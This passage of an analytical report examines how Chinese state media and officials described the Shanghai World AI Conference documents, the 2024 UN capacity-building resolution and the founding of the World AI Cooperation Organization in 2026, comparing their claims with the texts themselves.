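Editors had disagreed in 2024 about whether the declaration came from China or Shanghai, but in 2025 none of these outlets credited the city. Xinhua's Chinese release and the foreign ministry's English text both named the conference as the publisher. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that the conference had "adopted" the plan, a verb that implies participants agreed to it. Ma Zhaoxu implied the same by thanking "all countries for their contributions to its adoption". Neither account describes a vote or a negotiation.

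China Economic Net's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025) reported that the foreign ministry had released the Action Plan. The sentence appears in a list of who unveiled what, so it may mean only that the ministry presented the plan. Chen and Zhang attributed the release to China in their headline and to the conference in their first sentence. Outside China, Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributed the plan to the Chinese government.

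In August two commentaries went further and presented the Action Plan as a joint effort. Liang wrote of "China's joint release of the Action Plan with its international partners", and a commentary on a China Daily website described the plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners". Neither commentary names a partner, and neither does Ma Zhaoxu's speech. The ministry may well have consulted other governments, which would explain Ma's thanks, but without a named co-author there is no good reason to treat the plan as anything but a Chinese proposal.

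### Why the attendance figures differ

The reported number of countries at the conference ranges from about 30 to 73. Most of the gap seems to come from counting different things at different times.

- Sixth Tone gave around 1,200 representatives from 30 countries. China Economic Net had used nearly the same figures as a forecast, so Sixth Tone probably repeated an early estimate, even though its article came out after the conference closed.
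- China Daily gave more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 "countries and international organizations", but only for the opening ceremony.
- The Shanghai government counted 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions for the whole event. This fits People's Daily's figure of over 1,500 guests from more than 70.

Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeats the figure of 73 countries but adds that ministerial-level officials came from just over 30. The smaller number is more useful for judging diplomatic support, because a guest does not necessarily speak for their government. Chen and Zhang instead applied the figure of 73 countries to the 800 exhibiting companies, which looks like a mistake.

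### From proposal to treaty

Xi Jinping presented the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally done so at a multilateral leaders' summit.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describe the organization as independent, intergovernmental and headquartered in Shanghai. Both name Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as co-signatories. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, adds Belarus,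 Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. It lists the organization's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source.

Xi announced the organization's establishment the next day, at the 2026 conference. Xinhua's 2025 headline had credited the Chinese government with the proposal. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) credits mankind in its headline, although 29 governments had signed, and its second paragraph quotes Xi calling the organization "a major move by China".

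The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than the total from these two rounds. These reports name only 18 of the 38, and none of those 18 belongs to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. The decision, which Beijing Daily reprinted from Xinhua, is one sentence long. Xinhua's English-language *Roundup* (2026) mentioned the ratification in its headline after a law on cross-border corruption, and did not explain what the agreement contains.

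Three days later, at the foreign ministry's daily briefing, a reporter from The Paper simply asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, to say more about the ratification. The Paper's report (2026) gives Guo's answer without adding background. Xinhua's report on the same briefing includes the question but does not name the outlet that asked it.

Guo said that China was the first country to ratify, and that it would keep working to get the organization operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Neither report mentions how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect, how members will vote, or who will pay, so most of the practical questions from July 2025 were still unanswered in these reports.

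## How did the coverage link Shanghai to Xi's initiative and the UN, and does the link hold?

After both the 2024 and 2025 conferences, the He Yin column in People's Daily said the event was carrying out Xi's Initiative and cited China's work at the United Nations as part of the proof. The Shanghai documents support these two links to different degrees. They borrow from the Initiative but never mention it. The Action Plan does cite UN agreements by name, but this doesn't show how the UN viewed the conference.

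### The two He Yin columns

He Yin called the 2024 conference "an important step to implement" the Initiative (*2024 World AI Conference*, July 2024) and the 2025 conference "a major step in advancing" it (*Building global solidarity to advance AI for good*, August 2025).

Neither column mentions the Shanghai Declaration, though the 2024 column came out within a week of the Declaration's release. The 2025 column goes straight from the Initiative to the Action Plan, which it calls a highlight of the event, and then to the proposed organization.

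He Yin's 2024 column offers little evidence. He Yin wrote that the conference theme embodied the Initiative's principles, listed the forums, and claimed that more than 200,000 officials and representatives of companies, universities and other bodies had "built a broad consensus". Shanghai media counted about 300,000 visitors that year, most of whom presumably came to see the exhibition. The only substantial evidence in the column is a UN resolution, but the Chinese government had proposed it in New York, and it was not a product of the conference.

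The 2025 column is more concrete. Besides the donated weather-warning system, it mentions a "Group of Friends" on capacity-building that China co-hosts at the UN, and training workshops that China ran with the UN. These activities fit the Initiative's call to help developing countries. But He Yin also wrote that the Action Plan represented "a growing international consensus", without naming any government that supported it.

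According to Geopolitechs' *Proactively Engaging in and Leading the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the column's central mission is to promote and interpret Xi's political thought. He Yin would therefore probably have linked the conference to Xi's Initiative regardless of how the documents came about.

Other writers did include the Declaration. In July 2024 the overseas edition of People's Daily discussed it alongside the Initiative and the UN resolution, and that September Cai wrote that it "was developed to extend and implement" the Initiative's principles. The following summer, China Daily's editorial *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) instead went from the Initiative to the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which China had put forward in 2024, and then to the proposed organization. The plan may have been easier to use because it was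 clearly China's, whereas editors had never agreed on who issued the Declaration.

### What the documents share

Neither the Declaration nor the Action Plan names Xi or the Initiative, so any link between them has to come from their content.

| Idea | Initiative, 2023 | Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries | Yes | Yes, in almost the same words | Only "fairness and inclusiveness" |
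| Suppliers obey the receiving country's laws | Yes | Yes | Only respect for sovereignty in general |
| Testing AI by level of risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade and technology restrictions | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | "Avoid technical barriers" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Prudence about military AI | Yes | No | No |
| The UN | Discussions in the UN framework on a new institution | UN as "main channel" | UN as "main channel", plus support for two UN bodies |

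Cai's claim about the Declaration is believable. The Declaration's passages on equal rights and on obeying local laws are so close to the Initiative's that it almost certainly drew on them. The Action Plan is less closely tied to the Initiative. Testing AI by level of risk is a common idea in AI policy, so its presence in all three texts is weak evidence of borrowing, and the plan's standards for AI's use of energy and water are new.

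The most confrontational language disappeared after 2023. Leaving out Xi's name may have served the same purpose, because foreign participants can more easily welcome a text that doesn't credit one country's leader. People's Daily then credited Xi in its coverage for its own readers.

### The resolution of 1 July 2024

Three days before the 2024 conference opened, the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China had proposed. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones through training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". It covers only civilian AI and provides no new money. It asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

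The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, meaning no country objected strongly enough to force one. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The sponsors listed on the 25 June draft were mostly developing countries, including Algeria, Indonesia and Nigeria, and the United States joined later. Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as non-binding and "largely symbolic". That is a fair description of its legal force, but gaining the sponsorship of both the United States and most developing countries was still a diplomatic success for China.

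The claim that the resolution reflects Xi's Initiative began with Chinese diplomats and reached People's Daily through Xinhua. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) quoted a spokesperson for China's UN mission as saying that the text "fully reflects the core essence" of the Initiative. A day later, Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) made the same claim without attribution. A week after that, He Yin repeated Xinhua's sentences almost unchanged in People's Daily. The sentence praising China's "responsible approach and significant leadership" took the same route, starting with China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong.

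The resolution doesn't mention the Initiative, but it shares the aim of helping developing countries, and its call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" is close to Chinese complaints about American restrictions. "Fully" is still an overstatement, because the resolution refers to human rights five times, counting two titles of other documents, and the phrase "human rights" appears in neither the Declaration nor the Action Plan. Xinhua's two reports and He Yin's column don't use it either.

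Xinhua also made the resolution sound stronger on the UN's role than it is. Its first report said the resolution supports the UN in "playing a central role in international cooperation". The original refers to the UN's central and coordinating role in "international development cooperation". That phrase is about development work, but without the word "development" it could easily cover AI governance. Unlike the Declaration a few days later, the resolution does not make the UN the main channel for governing AI.

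### The American resolution that came first

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China backed. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), records that the Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote too, and that more than 120 countries besides the United States backed it.

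The American resolution covers safe and trustworthy AI in general, including privacy, human rights and monitoring for risks, while the Chinese one focuses on capacity-building. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu called them complementary and said China was "very appreciative" of the American role in the process. The Chinese text also reaffirms the American resolution, citing it by its full title.

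Chinese state media reported the March resolution when it passed. Global Times' *Cooperation among major countries important to AI devt* (2024) noted that the United States had submitted it, and quoted analysts who saw China's support as a sign of its responsible attitude. But later coverage left the resolution out. He Yin's column of 3 April, which Geopolitechs published in Chinese and English, listed China's diplomatic work on AI, from the British safety summit to technical standards bodies, but didn't mention the resolution, which China had co-sponsored two weeks earlier. Xinhua's two July reports and the later He Yin columns also omitted it.

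Xinhua and He Yin correctly called the Chinese resolution the UN's first on AI *capacity-building*, but a reader who didn't know about the US-led AI resolution adopted in March 2024 could still conclude that China had been the first to bring AI to the General Assembly.

The omission also hides a problem with He Yin's argument. He Yin claimed in the 2024 column that the resolution's adoption "proved" that a "small yard, high fence" policy went against the interests of all parties. But the United States co-sponsored the resolution while keeping its export controls. Ten days before the resolution passed, it had also proposed new limits on investment in Chinese AI, which Fu criticised on the day of the vote. Both governments evidently thought the text was compatible with their own policies, so it can't have settled the dispute between them.

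### The Compact, the panel and the Dialogue

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. In its technology annex, the Global Digital Compact, they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would discuss policy.

The Action Plan's firmest link to the UN is through the Pact and the Compact. The official text mentions both in its introduction and devotes its eleventh action to carrying them out. That action calls for the "early operation" of the panel and the Dialogue, which did not yet exist. On 26 August 2025, a month after the plan came out, the General Assembly set out how they would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The UN General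 Assembly (2025) opened that decision by recalling both the American and the Chinese resolutions of 2024.

The Action Plan thus gave specific support to a UN process already under way. He Yin's August 2025 column describes China as fulfilling its commitments under the Pact and the Compact but mentions neither the panel nor the Dialogue, although they were the clearest evidence available that the Shanghai document supported the UN.

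### Did the UN endorse any of this?

The General Assembly adopted the capacity-building resolution. Neither the Declaration nor the Action Plan claims that the Assembly adopted it too, and none of the Chinese coverage reports that the Assembly adopted either one. The timing made the resolution and the Declaration easy to confuse in 2024. During that year's conference, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dai Bing, promoted the resolution at a special briefing in Shanghai, as New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) reported.

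UN officials have also attended the conference. The head of the UN's industrial development agency opened a centre there in 2024, and People's Daily correspondents quoted UN Under-Secretary-General Tshilidzi Marwala in 2025 calling for cooperation and fair, sustainable growth. Their summary of his remarks includes no comment on the Action Plan. UNDP (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres came in person in 2026 with a delegation that included the head of the UN's development programme. Their attendance shows that the UN takes the conference seriously, but officials attend many events without adopting the host's documents.

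At the opening ceremony on 17 July 2026, Guterres called the Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO "its natural development" (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). This is praise for the organization from the UN's most senior official, and it gives outside support to the sequence in Chinese coverage, at least for its first and last steps.

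In the same speech, though, Guterres said governments should discuss the rules in the UN's Global Dialogue. He said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", then that "the table has now been built" through the Dialogue.

Xinhua quoted the "natural development" remark and the line about the seat, but left out the UN's Dialogue. Because its article was about the founding of WAICO, a reader would naturally assume the seat was at WAICO. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) quoted the same line about the seat and described the Dialogue, but left out the remark about the Initiative and never mentioned WAICO.

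The speech does not commit the UN to joining, funding or supervising WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accurately reported that Guterres "spoke highly" of China's proposal to establish it. But his praise is not an endorsement by the UN's 193 member states, which have their own procedures for deciding such matters.

### Does WAICO support the UN or compete with it?

China says WAICO supports the UN. According to The Paper's July 2026 essay, the founding agreement describes an independent organization that follows the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and is open to all countries. In People's Daily that November, Wan Zhe, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, described WAICO as a platform for practical work such as technical assistance, shared knowledge and joint research. On this view, WAICO's practical work complements the UN's role as the general forum.

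This argument has some merit. China backed the panel and the Dialogue in the Action Plan and was one of more than 20 countries that nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. Governments also work on AI through other bodies outside the UN, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and few people would call that an attack on the UN.

However, the division of labour is less clear than Wan suggests. According to The Paper's summary, the founding agreement gives WAICO the aim of promoting "global governance" as well as cooperation. WAICO's planned work on aligning countries' rules and standards overlaps with the Dialogue, and its practical work overlaps with the UN's. In Shanghai, Guterres asked for support for the UN network and announced forthcoming recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, both meant to help developing countries. A foreign ministry with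 only a few AI specialists might have to choose which meetings to attend.

WAICO also doesn't quite match what Chinese writers had described earlier. The Initiative had left open whether a new institution would be a UN body. In an April 2024 column, He Yin read it more narrowly, writing that China explicitly supported establishing governance institutions *under* the UN framework. That September, Cai wrote of a cooperation network "within the United Nations" and praised China's documents for not limiting cooperation to "membership". China then founded an independent organization with members. WAICO could still make a formal agreement with the UN, as the World Health Organization did, but The Paper's account of the founding agreement doesn't mention one.

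The language about the UN may have softened as well. The Declaration and the Action Plan both call the UN the "main channel". In his 2026 speech, as The Paper quoted it, Xi spoke of the UN's "important role" (重要作用). Wan listed the UN and WAICO side by side as platforms where developing countries should take common positions. This is too little evidence to show a change of policy, since Chinese officials use both phrases.

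Searches found no study by a research institute outside China of how WAICO and the UN would fit together, so the case for competition rests mainly on these overlaps. WAICO's membership seems to limit any rivalry for now. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that the first 29 members included Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Even with 38 members, WAICO has about a fifth as many as the UN. It can't replace the Dialogue as a forum for everyone, but it could still draw money and attention away from the Dialogue.

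### The Paper's version of the story

By July 2026, The Paper had described these events in an essay as three leaps by China in global AI governance, from "putting forward ideas" to "making rules" to "building platforms".

The formula changes further down, where the essay gives dates. The idea is the Initiative in 2023 and the platform is WAICO in 2026, but the middle step is now "launching actions". The essay's example of this step is the 2024 capacity-building plan, which China Daily had also used. "Actions" is the better word, because the Declaration and the Action Plan are not binding and the essay's timeline contains no set of rules that would justify the first version.

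The essay similarly overstates the status of the 2026 Chair's Statement, a 15-point summary of the conference's conclusions. The Paper called it a framework that the participating countries and international organisations had "jointly confirmed". In diplomacy, chairs usually issue such statements in their own name, often to avoid negotiating a text that everyone must approve. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which printed an excerpt, lists Guterres among those who "attended", a weaker claim than joint confirmation.

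The timeline omits both the Declaration and the Action Plan. It also has no entry for 2025, although elsewhere in the essay The Paper quotes Xi recalling that WAICO had been only an idea a year earlier.
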